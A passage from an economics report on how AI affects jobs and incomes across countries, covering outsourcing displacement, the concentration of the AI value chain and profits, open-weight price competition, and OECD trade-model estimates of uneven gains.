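Low exposure to automation is less of a benefit to workers who cannot use AI where it would help them. Gmyrek and colleagues added data on internet access for 49 countries and found that, of 442 million jobs that AI could augment, 67 million (15%) were held by workers without internet access.

Workers whom AI could help are far less likely to have internet access in the poorest countries. Shop assistants, who could use AI for stock and sales records, hold 6.7% of jobs in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all of the Polish assistants have internet access, compared with 4.3% of those in Guinea-Bissau. People whose jobs AI could automate are much more likely to have access. In low-income countries, 72% of graduates in such jobs are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that disruption may reach poor countries sooner than the productivity gains.

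An earlier study of Latin America by the World Bank and the ILO found the same imbalance. About 2–5% of jobs there were at risk of full automation. Poor digital access prevented productivity gains in up to half of the jobs that could become more productive, or about 17 million jobs.

The argument has some weak points. Across the 49 countries, 85% of the jobs that AI could improve are held by people who already have internet access. The imbalance is greatest in low-income countries, where less than 3% of jobs are open to automation. The researchers also measured whether people had internet access at home or on their own devices, and had to predict this for 18 of the countries. A worker's own access matters a great deal for using AI but little for being replaced by it, since a bank with internet access can automate the job of a clerk who has never been online.

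The few jobs at risk are also among the best available. In Senegal, 30% of workers in the richest fifth of households have jobs exposed to AI, compared with 6% in the poorest fifth. Clerical jobs once gave many women in today's rich countries a way into paid work. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI takes over clerical work before poorer countries have created many clerical jobs.

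### Call centres, back offices and beginners' software jobs

Jobs in poorer countries are generally less exposed to AI, but the largest exception is work done for customers in richer countries. *Business process outsourcing* is the sale of office work, such as answering calls or keeping accounts, to another firm, often in a country with lower wages. It employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines, according to the World Bank. This is a small share of a population of more than 110 million, but the jobs pay decently and bring in foreign currency. India sells similar services and a lot of software.

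Outsourced work is unusually easy to move. An American bank can replace its call centre in Manila by signing a contract with a company in California, which a Kenyan hospital can't do with its nurses. The Philippine workers could lose their jobs even if no business in the Philippines ever used AI.

*Who Takes the Hit?*, a World Bank background paper, looks for signs of displacement in 555 million online job advertisements from 84 countries, posted between early 2021 and mid-2025. It ranks occupations by how easily AI could substitute for the worker, then compares the more and less vulnerable halves before and after ChatGPT's release. It also adjusts for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, the main rival explanation in rich countries. AMRO (2026), a research organisation for East and South-East Asian governments, has summarised the paper.

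In high-income countries, job advertisements for the more vulnerable occupations fell by 5.8% relative to the others, and the effect grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the effect was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

That average is not very reassuring for India or the Philippines. Among countries with similar incomes, displacement was greater where people used more AI, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where the economy specialised in selling digital services abroad. Many of these traits are also selling points for outsourcing companies. The data largely miss the informal jobs that most people in poor countries do, such as street vending, because these are rarely advertised online.

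Evidence from South Asia is more worrying. The World Bank reports that generative AI has reduced monthly job listings there by about 20% in the white-collar occupations where it can most easily replace people. In India, entry-level workers have suffered disproportionately. A separate comparison of all kinds of jobs at about 196,000 South Asian firms finds a much smaller effect. An increase in AI exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a 1.6% fall in job advertisements after ChatGPT's release.

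The fall was larger at local branches of multinationals and at firms with foreign customers than at firms that sold only at home. Foreign companies may be using software to do work they had outsourced to South Asia, but globally connected firms may also have adopted AI faster in their own offices, which would produce the same pattern without any lost contracts. Job postings in China also fell after generative AI arrived, especially those for beginners and highly educated workers, so lost contracts are probably not the whole explanation in Asia.

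As in France, employment may also have fallen much less than hiring.

The sharpest decline was on one of the largest online marketplaces for freelance work, where most customers are in rich countries and most workers in poorer ones. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Betai and Chen which found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of positions outsourced to developing countries fell by an average of 39% and their total value by 48%, which implies that the average remaining position was worth about 15% less. (The World Bank dates a 39% fall to 2025, but seems to be describing the same result.) Freelancers are easy to drop, since a customer who wants a product description can try a chatbot first. Call centres are probably harder to replace because they usually have contracts and trained staff, so the rest of the industry may follow the freelance market later or may not follow it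 at all.

According to the World Bank, some studies find that AI increases the offshoring of services by making workers abroad more productive, while others find no measurable effect.

### Other ways to lose income from abroad

The risk to export jobs depends on what a country sells. Ethiopia and Viet Nam have many workers in farming or manufacturing, and the World Bank expects AI to have a modest effect on their export jobs. In Egypt, Ghana and Indonesia, many people have moved from farms into shops and similar services. These countries' export-linked jobs are more open to augmentation than to replacement, and the World Bank thinks employment is more likely to rise there.

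A national average can hide the risk to a country's service exports, as it does in Egypt. Elsewhere in the same report, the World Bank lists Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as regional centres for service exports that could suffer if AI displaces workers. Youth unemployment in some countries of the wider region exceeds 25–30%, and many of the unemployed are educated people looking for their first job.

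A country can also depend on jobs in a neighbour's economy. Murugan points to Tajikistan, where money sent home from Russia equals 37% of GDP. Tajikistan's own exposure to AI is below average, but it rises above average when Murugan factors in this income and Russia's high exposure. This adjustment probably overstates the danger if most Tajik migrants do manual work, such as construction, which today's AI can't do.

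### What happens when a contract goes to an AI company

Suppose a British insurer pays a Philippine company $100 million a year to answer customers' calls, and the company spends $60 million of that on wages. The insurer then switches to an AI service from an American company for $20 million. The table is based on an assumed Philippine tax of 20% on wages.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
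| Insurer's spending on calls | $100m | $20m | −$80m |
| Philippine company's revenue | $100m | $0 | −$100m |
| Wages within that revenue | $60m | $0 | −$60m |
| Tax on those wages | $12m | $0 | −$12m |
| American AI company's revenue | $0 | $20m | +$20m |

The other $40 million of the Philippine company's revenue had gone to profit and to costs such as office rent and electricity, so landlords and suppliers lose business too. The Philippines also loses $100 million of foreign currency, which it could have used to import fuel or medicine.

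The eventual loss depends on what the workers do next. If they all find jobs at half their old pay, the country loses $30 million in wages instead of $60 million, and $6 million in tax instead of $12 million. The insurer's $80 million saving and the AI company's $20 million in revenue add up to what the Philippine company lost, so at first the money has only moved from one company to the other two. The world as a whole gains if the former call-centre staff, and the offices they used, produce something worth more than it costs to run the AI.

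If the call centre had been in Leeds, the British government could have taxed the insurer's higher profits and used the money for unemployment benefits or retraining. At a 20% rate, an extra $80 million of profit would bring in $16 million. With the call centre in Manila, Britain can still collect that money and the United States can tax the AI company's profits, but the unemployed workers are in the Philippines, whose government has just lost revenue and can tax neither company's gains.

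This is close to the mismatch Lee described, except that the biggest winner here is Britain, which buys the AI. Lee expected most of the gain to go to the AI supplier's country, but that would happen only if the supplier could charge far more. If no rival offered a comparable service, the American company might charge $90 million, leaving the insurer with a saving of $10 million. The Philippines would lose the same amount at either price.

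### Whether exporters can sell AI-assisted work

Outsourcing companies can use AI too. Yan Liu, an economist at the World Bank, argues that poorer countries that adopt AI successfully and in time could gain a new competitive edge in high-skill services or manufacturing. Cheaper services could also attract more customers, as in the translation agency example.

Suppose the Philippine company keeps the insurer's contract by using AI to halve the labour it needs. It now charges $70 million, 30% less than before, which covers $30 million in wages, $10 million for AI and $30 million for everything else, including profit. To keep its whole staff, it must sell twice as many calls as before, which would bring in $140 million. The price elasticity of demand would have to be about 1.9 for the price cut to double the number of calls sold.

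Making calls cheaper to answer probably won't increase their number much, since the number of car accidents, for example, doesn't depend on an insurer's phone costs. But the Philippine company could still grow by taking work from call centres in rich countries. With good machine translation, an agent in Manila who speaks no German could serve customers in Munich. The World Bank cites studies suggesting that translation of this quality could make many more services tradable and perhaps even support a development path based on services. The possibility of winning work from abroad seems to merit more weight than the hope that customers will buy more.

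The company also has to compete with a fully automated rival that charges $20 million. A customer would have to value human agents enough to pay $50 million more for them. That seems plausible for a disputed claim after a house fire, but much less so for a forgotten password. The World Bank describes a Philippine call-centre worker, Perlah, whose AI tool listens to calls and suggests answers, some of them wrong. Many clients still prefer to talk to a person, but Perlah worries about how long that will last.

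The World Bank surveyed more than 4,200 firms in the United States and six developing countries, including India, and on average they expected AI to increase their staff by 6–7% over three years. This offers little reassurance to outsourcing companies, because the survey covered many kinds of firms and a call centre's future depends more on its customers' plans than on its own.

The freelance marketplace partly tests the optimistic view, and the results are poor. Workers there could use AI as easily as anyone, yet customers bought less of their work and spent less on it in total. Gmyrek and colleagues note that a relatively small group of freelancers moved into more complex and valuable tasks. Selling AI-assisted work will probably keep some exporters in business and many of their experienced staff employed, but it offers less to beginners whose first job would have been answering simple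 questions.

### Jobs that never appear

Countries without large outsourcing industries have also hoped to export services, which offer a way to earn foreign currency without first building factories. According to the World Bank, finance, professional services and information technology provided only 2% of jobs in Kenya but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Across low- and middle-income countries, the industries most exposed to AI increased their share of employment between 2012 and 2023, while the share in the least exposed industries shrank.

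AI could stop this growth without anyone losing a job. For example, a call centre that would have opened in Nairobi in 2030 might never open, and the people who would have worked there would stay in worse jobs. Studies of displacement will miss most of this, because they measure falls in existing hiring and employment.

Lee's claim that large populations will become a liability is most plausible here. Liu writes that about 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade. Outsourcing could never have employed more than a small fraction of them, so its decline would not by itself cause the mass unemployment Lee predicted. The larger danger is that, because of AI, people leaving farms can rely less on finding office work. The World Bank calculates that if poorer countries' mix of jobs moved towards that of today's rich countries, total exposure to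 AI would reach just over 30% of employment by 2035, instead of 25%.

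## Who makes AI and who earns from it

Part of the $20 million that the British insurer pays its American AI supplier goes to companies in other countries. Testing Lee's second premise, that most of the profits would go to American and Chinese firms, therefore requires looking at every stage of the value chain.

| Stage | Leading firms | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Huawei | United States, China |
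| Chip making | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Chip-making machines | ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | Netherlands, Japan, United States |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot, DeepSeek | United States, China |
| Applications | Thousands of firms, including the model companies | Many countries |

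### From chips to applications

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, supply much of the rest. China's main challenger is Huawei. Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the industry.)

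Nvidia has no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. AI chips also need very fast memory, and almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI calculates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

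Taiwan and South Korea are therefore also AI-rich states by the definition used here, because their firms earn money from making a large share of the leading chips and memory. Lee divides the world into the United States, China and everyone else, which puts both countries in the last group.

The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Compute is a better measure, because a count of data centres gives a small server building the same weight as a giant AI facility. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, gives a similar American share of 74%, though its data cover only 10–20% of the world's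 capacity.

Ownership of AI compute is even more lopsided. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the American cloud and internet companies called hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's total.

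Among model companies, Anthropic was selling at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September 2026 and OpenAI at about $40 billion. Six leading Chinese developers, including ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, together sold about $11 billion, roughly a tenth of the two American companies' combined sales, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026). The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI does not (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). The Chinese total also understates what AI earns in China, because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to their models and exclude income such as the extra advertising that AI brings in.

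Applications are the easiest stage to enter, since a small company can build a product on somebody else's model. However, the model companies also compete with these customers, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. So far, income has not spread very widely. Among 34 leading AI start-ups with combined revenue of nearly $80 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic took 89%, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, which leaves about $9 billion for the other 32. These figures cover only start-ups, so they leave out gains such as the profit a Brazilian bank makes by using AI to approve loans more cheaply.

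### What became of the companies Lee named

In the 2017 article, Lee listed seven companies that he thought were coming to dominate the consumer markets for AI: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. He also named Google, Tesla and Uber as leaders in self-driving cars, and mentioned three Chinese companies that specialise in recognising speech or faces: iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime.

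The four American internet companies have done well, mostly as owners of computing power. Of the seven, only Google also makes one of the very best models. Alibaba is a major developer of open-weight models but sells only about $2.4 billion of access to them a year. The specialists have done worse. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, and Megvii gave up its plan for a Shanghai stock listing in 2024.

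Some of the biggest winners were not on the list. Nvidia was then best known for video-game graphics, OpenAI was a small non-profit laboratory, and Anthropic was founded only in 2021. Lee was right that American companies would lead, but he overestimated how much existing users and data would protect the leaders of 2017. He also expected China to earn far more than it has.

### Why so few companies lead

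High fixed costs are the simplest explanation. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train, according to the White House chapter. That comes to $490 per customer with a million customers, but only $4.90 with 100 million. A company with more customers can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. From 2016 to 2024, the cost of the hardware and energy used to train a leading model grew about 2.4-fold a year, or nearly 14-fold every three years.

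Few companies can keep up with the leading AI developers' spending on compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A company with less compute can also run fewer experiments, so it learns more slowly what works.

But being first costs much more than catching up. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think, which matches Grok 4 closely on several tests even though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). OLMo achieves this because its developers chose and cleaned their training data carefully. High fixed costs limit how many companies can build the most advanced models, but they don't prevent others from building models that are somewhat behind.

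Lee put more weight on user data, but this part of his argument is much weaker now, as he largely accepts. Once a language model has learned from public text, developers train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. This requires a lot of compute and well-designed problems, but no user data. User data mainly help afterwards, when developers use people's reactions to learn which answers they prefer.

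The companies with the most users don't necessarily have the best models or the most income. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users, but ByteDance's models bring in a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic has roughly one-twentieth as many users as OpenAI, according to The State of AI's *Industry & Platforms*, but its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was probably higher. Its customers include many programmers and businesses, who pay far more than people chatting for free.

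The data argument may become somewhat stronger again as AI takes on longer jobs. When an agent fixes a program or processes an insurance claim, the company running it can learn whether the customer accepted the work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says closed developers could pull ahead by training on such feedback. Developers of open-weight models are at a disadvantage because much of their models' use takes place on other companies' computers, where they can't see it.

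Talent and capital also tend to cluster, because engineers who want to work on the best models move to the best-funded companies, and investors put their money where the engineers are. However, the two no longer cluster in the same country. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, according to *AI's Economic Winners*, a 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. China still earns less from AI than the United States, which suggests that researchers are not the scarcest ingredient.

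Private investment in AI is much more heavily concentrated in the United States. Between 2013 and 2024, it totaled more than $470 billion there and roughly $50 billion in the European Union, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. In 2024, the United States received $109 billion and China, in second place, received $9 billion. The gap widened in 2025, when the United States received $285.9 billion and China $12.4 billion, according to Stanford figures on the website *US vs China*.

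That ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates the American lead, because private investment leaves out most Chinese state money and what large companies spend on their own data centres. The American research firm Rhodium Group estimates in *Examining China's AI Financing* that Chinese companies will spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States, a ratio closer to 6 to 1. Chinese developers have also found it easier to raise money this year. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 9 billion yuan in all of 2025, according to Rhodium figures in *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

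AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose that one company is three months ahead of its rivals and that its best model, which it hasn't released, doubles the speed of its research. After a year it has done what would take its rivals two years, so it is 15 months ahead. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on such tools. The value of their coding-agent use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Discoveries don't rise in proportion to spending on tools, though, and rivals can buy similar tools once a company releases them. If AI tools were already widening the lead, open-weight models should be falling further behind, and so far that isn't clearly happening.

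### Market value, revenue, profit and rent

Revenue is what customers pay a company, and profit is what remains after costs. A company's market value is what investors would pay for all of it, which depends mostly on the profits they expect. Lee's argument depends on profit, and is stronger if that profit is rent, because a government can tax rent heavily without driving the supplier away.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI reportedly took in about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. In effect, its investors were covering part of the cost of serving its customers, and there was no profit to share through a welfare system.

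Nvidia is the opposite case. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, it reported revenue of $57 billion and an operating profit of $36 billion, or 63 cents on the dollar. Its costs were therefore $21 billion. Suppose Nvidia would keep making chips for a profit of 20% of revenue. It could then have covered its costs with about $26 billion of sales, and the other $31 billion would be rent. (The true figure is probably lower, because some of the profit rewards years of research that might have failed.)

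A company can have market power and still lose money. Rhodium estimates, reported by 凤凰网, put *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, at about 65% for Anthropic, 45% for DeepSeek, 26% for Zhipu and 18% for MiniMax. Nvidia's was about 73%, not much higher than Anthropic's. But Anthropic has to keep paying for new models. It and OpenAI together burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training, according to The Decoder. If they could train less without losing customers to competitors, much of that money would become profit. As long as they can't, training is an ordinary cost of staying in business.

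Much of the spending on AI currently goes to the companies that make chips, memory and other equipment. The hyperscalers are paying for it partly by running down their *free cash flow*, the cash left after running costs and investment. At the five large American companies, free cash flow fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rhodium Group. Even if the six-month figure is doubled to cover a full year, the drop is 85%. At Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, the three Chinese internet companies on Lee's list, it fell from 170 billion yuan to minus 16 billion over the same periods. The return on the investment has yet to arrive, but these companies still own the data centres they bought, so the figures don't mean that they are making losses.

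Investors expect that it will. Rhodium estimates that OpenAI is worth 34 times its annual revenue and Anthropic 21 times, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). With revenue of $40 billion and $65 billion respectively, each would be worth nearly $1.4 trillion. DeepSeek is valued at 163 times its revenue. These valuations are based on expected earnings, which a government can't use to pay unemployment benefits now, although citizens who own shares may be able to sell them.

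### Falling prices and open-weight models

Competition could keep AI companies from ever earning the large profits. The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling at least ninefold a year, and up to 900-fold for some abilities, according to 2025 research cited in the White House chapter. At the slower rate, a task that costs $9 today would cost $1 next year and 11 cents the year after. The newest models don't necessarily get cheaper, but customers satisfied with last year's quality can save a great deal.

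Open-weight models add to this pressure because any company with suitable hardware can sell access to them. On August 26, 2026, Zhipu published the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among companies that run AI models. A day later, 12 other companies were offering it. By September 15 there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, according to Epoch AI's research as reported by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*. Zhipu lost most of its sales there even though total use of the model grew by 17% over the same period. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

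The quality gap between open and closed models is fairly small. For each leading open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models had similar lags at release, 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

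Both measures may understate how far open models lag. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, but they can't see the questions on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of roughly 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. The gap is also larger in some fields. In cybersecurity, open models were six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

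Open models also tend to be cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that the best open model in September scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price. Another open model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Many customers would accept a slightly lower score to save that much, which limits what a closed developer can charge for routine work such as sorting invoices.

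### Why a short lag can still be profitable

If a company releases a new leading model every three months and open models take three months to match each one, a customer who needs the best model must always buy from that company, even though each model's advantage lasts only three months. This is close to what has been happening. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, 84 days apart, and by December Fable 5.2 was in the lead. If open models took only one month to catch up, the company would have a model they hadn't matched for only a third of the time.

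Some customers will pay a lot to get a better model three months earlier. A bank wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do, and a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour can justify an expensive model that saves an afternoon. On an American marketplace for AI models run by the software company Vercel, Anthropic received 65% of spending and processed 30% of the text, according to The State of AI. Its customers paid about 4.3 times as much per unit of text as other companies' customers.

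The premium for closed models doesn't seem to be disappearing. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that closed models typically cost 5.6 times as much as open ones and that the gap has not measurably changed since 2023. The analysis didn't adjust for quality, so part of the difference reflects better models.

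The evidence so far fits Lee's more recent expectation that closed models will earn most of the money while open models reach most of the people. It fits his 2017 expectation less well because China's developers have users, researchers and competitive models but little of the income. Whether the premium becomes lasting rent depends on the cost of staying three months ahead. If that cost keeps rising as fast as sales, the leaders may earn only ordinary profits while their suppliers earn the rent.

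### Who owns the shares

A company's profits belong to its shareholders, who often live in other countries. Foreign investors own roughly 70% of TSMC, and much of the profit from making the world's AI chips therefore leaves Taiwan. In the United States, foreign investors own a little under a fifth of shares. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds, on average, about 1.5% of the world's listed companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Prosus, a Dutch investment company controlled by Naspers of South Africa, owns more than a fifth of Tencent.

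The model companies have foreign owners too. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, held about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also owe other companies a share of their revenue, whether or not they make a profit. OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder.

Chinese state funds and related institutions provided about 25% of direct investment in the country's AI in 2026, and 47% in chips and servers, according to 凤凰网. The state could therefore receive part of any future profits as an owner, without having to tax them.

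Foreign ownership spreads the profits beyond the United States and China, but mostly to people and governments that already have savings. A Norwegian pensioner gains when Nvidia's share price rises. A Kenyan pension fund gains almost nothing because it keeps most of its money in government bonds and other local assets, and a Kenyan farmer without a pension gains nothing. A poor country could in principle buy shares in AI companies as insurance against losing jobs to them, but it would need the money before the jobs disappeared.

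## How the gains from AI cross borders

A Kenyan farmer who owns no shares in AI companies can still gain from AI, for example by asking a chatbot why the maize is turning yellow, or by paying less for a medicine that a foreign company uses AI to make more cheaply. If gains like these are large, a country can benefit greatly from AI without owning any of it, and it matters less that the profits go abroad.

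### Who uses AI, and for what

The World Bank estimates that about 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. The gap is wider across whole populations, because a far smaller share of people in low-income countries are online.

ChatGPT use is only a rough guide to economic gains. A student who asks for help with one essay counts as a user, and so does an engineer who works with it all day. Use by firms matters more for output. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, distinguish between firms that use AI for anything at all and firms that use it in their core business, as a bank does when it assesses loans with AI. (They work at Harvard's Growth Lab and at the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries.)

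In 2024, about 14% of European firms used AI at all and only 3% used it in their core business, compared with 9% and 4% of American firms. Overall use has grown quickly since then. Intensive use in core business averaged about 4% across the OECD in 2024, ranging from 0.2% in Mexico to 7% in Ireland. Mexico has no comparable survey, so its figure is predicted from the country's skills, innovation and internet infrastructure.

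The figures for India are far less certain. The same prediction method gives a rate of 0.04%. But several informal surveys suggest that Indian and Chinese firms use AI about 50% more than American ones, which would put India at 9.3%, more than 200 times higher. Filippucci and colleagues mostly use the higher figure, so their forecast of large gains for India depends on a number that could be badly wrong.

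### From an hour saved to a country's income

Filippucci and colleagues estimate how much AI will add to incomes over ten years in the OECD and the G20, a group of large economies. For each industry in each country, they multiply three numbers:

productivity gain = gain per task × exposure × rise in adoption

They set the gain per task at 30% everywhere, which is the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. Experiments have found gains from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. Exposure here is measured for a whole industry, and is about half in finance and 10–20% in construction. The rise in adoption is the increase in the share of firms that use AI intensively in their core business.

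An industry with an exposure of 0.5 gains 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 6% over ten years in a country where adoption rises by 40 percentage points. The same industry gains 1.2% in a country where adoption rises by 8 points. Both countries have access to the same AI, but the first gains five times as much because more of its firms use it.

Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI adoption will follow the S-shaped path of earlier technologies, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off. They project that by 2034, 30–60% of firms in leading countries such as Ireland, South Korea and the United States will use AI intensively, depending on the scenario, compared with 2–10% in Mexico and Colombia.

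Filippucci and colleagues then put the industry gains into a model of world trade that calculates how prices, sales and incomes adjust. They multiply the result by 1.5 to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity tends to bring. The table shows how much AI adds to annual growth in income per person in the OECD countries that gain the least and the most.

| If AI spreads as fast as | Smallest gain (points a year) | Largest gain (points a year) |
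|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Computers and the internet | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Mobile phones | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row is the central estimate. The electricity scenario also assumes less capable AI than the other two. Its pace of adoption already looks too slow, since the share of firms using AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States. If adoption stayed on that path, AI would spread about as fast as mobile phones did.

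Luxembourg and Switzerland are near the top of the range with the United States, though neither has a company that makes frontier models. They gain so much because they have large financial and professional firms that are likely to use AI. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom because they have fewer such firms and adopt AI more slowly. In this model, a country's gains depend on how it uses AI and not on who owns it.

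### Cheaper imports and tougher competition

Trade can bring some of the gains to a country whose own firms barely use AI. Suppose a country spends 30% of its income on imports and earns the same amount from exports. AI makes foreign producers more efficient, and the country's imports become 5% cheaper. It can now buy the same imports for 28.5% of its income, a gain equal to 1.5% of its income.

However, some of those foreign producers also compete with the country's exporters. If its exporters have to cut prices by 4% to keep customers, the country loses 1.2% of its income and its net gain is only 0.3%. If they have to cut prices by 6%, the country ends up 0.3% poorer, even though everything it imports has become cheaper.

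The difference between these two outcomes comes from the *terms of trade*, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. If export prices fall by 4% and import prices by 5%, the terms of trade improve slightly. If export prices fall by 6% instead, the terms of trade get worse. A country can gain from AI even when its terms of trade get worse, provided its exporters use AI too. A software company that can write programs at half the cost may be willing to sell them for 30% less.

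Filippucci and colleagues ran their model repeatedly, each time with a different country not adopting AI while all the others did, to see how well a country could do on cheaper imports alone. When the median OECD country was the one without AI, its income growth rose by only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3% over ten years. Lost sales and lower export prices cancelled out most of the benefit of cheaper imports.

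The size of that loss depends on what a country sells. Britain exports a lot of financial services and Israel a lot of software, both of which AI makes much cheaper to produce. If either failed to adopt AI, it would become less competitive and lose about 0.2 points a year, around a quarter of what it stands to gain from AI in the central scenario. Norway and Australia would also lose heavily, because customers can easily replace one country's oil or ore with another's.

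When every country adopts AI to some extent, cheaper imports account for up to half of the gains in the OECD's Latin American and Central and Eastern European members. But Latin American countries are among those that benefit least, so even half of their gains is a small amount.

Trade may also help countries learn. A Mexican car-parts factory that buys from an American supplier may see how the supplier manages its stock with AI and copy the method. Filippucci and colleagues first assumed that knowledge about AI spreads between trading partners the way patents suggest knowledge about inventions does. This assumption made little difference to their results.

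They then tried an effect about six times stronger, chosen so that adoption in Latin America would rise as much as in the slowest EU countries. Mexico's gains roughly tripled, and those of Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica rose by 40–90%. The result shows how much Latin America would gain if it learned that fast, but it isn't evidence that it will.

### How wide the gap would become

An extra 0.95 percentage points of growth a year makes a country about 10% richer after ten years than it would have been without AI, while an extra 0.1 points makes it 1% richer. If two countries both started with an income of $20,000 per person and AI were the only source of growth, the first would reach about $22,000, which is about 9% more than the second's $20,200.

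This is tiny compared with how far incomes diverged after the Industrial Revolution. In 1800, Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's, and today it is about 25 times, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) by Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder. Virtually every country became richer over that time, as the Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* points out, but some gained far more than others.

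The comparison is less reassuring when you look at the pace. The industrial gap grew fivefold over about 225 years, an average of only 0.7% a year. In the model, the country that gains most from AI pulls away from the one that gains least by a little over 0.8% a year, a rate at which the ratio between them would grow fivefold in about 190 years. The industrial gap became so large mostly because it kept widening for so long.

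Filippucci and colleagues expect the gap in adoption to close eventually. They assume that every country follows the same S-shaped path but some start later. Mexico's use of AI would then keep rising after use in the United States had levelled off. But if countries that start late also level off at a lower rate of use, part of the gap will be permanent.

Most of the difference between countries' gains comes from how widely they adopt AI, which governments can influence. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even the countries that gain least would add 0.7 percentage points a year to their productivity growth, instead of about 0.1. The rest of the difference comes from each country's mix of industries, which is harder to change.

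### What the OECD and Harvard model leaves out

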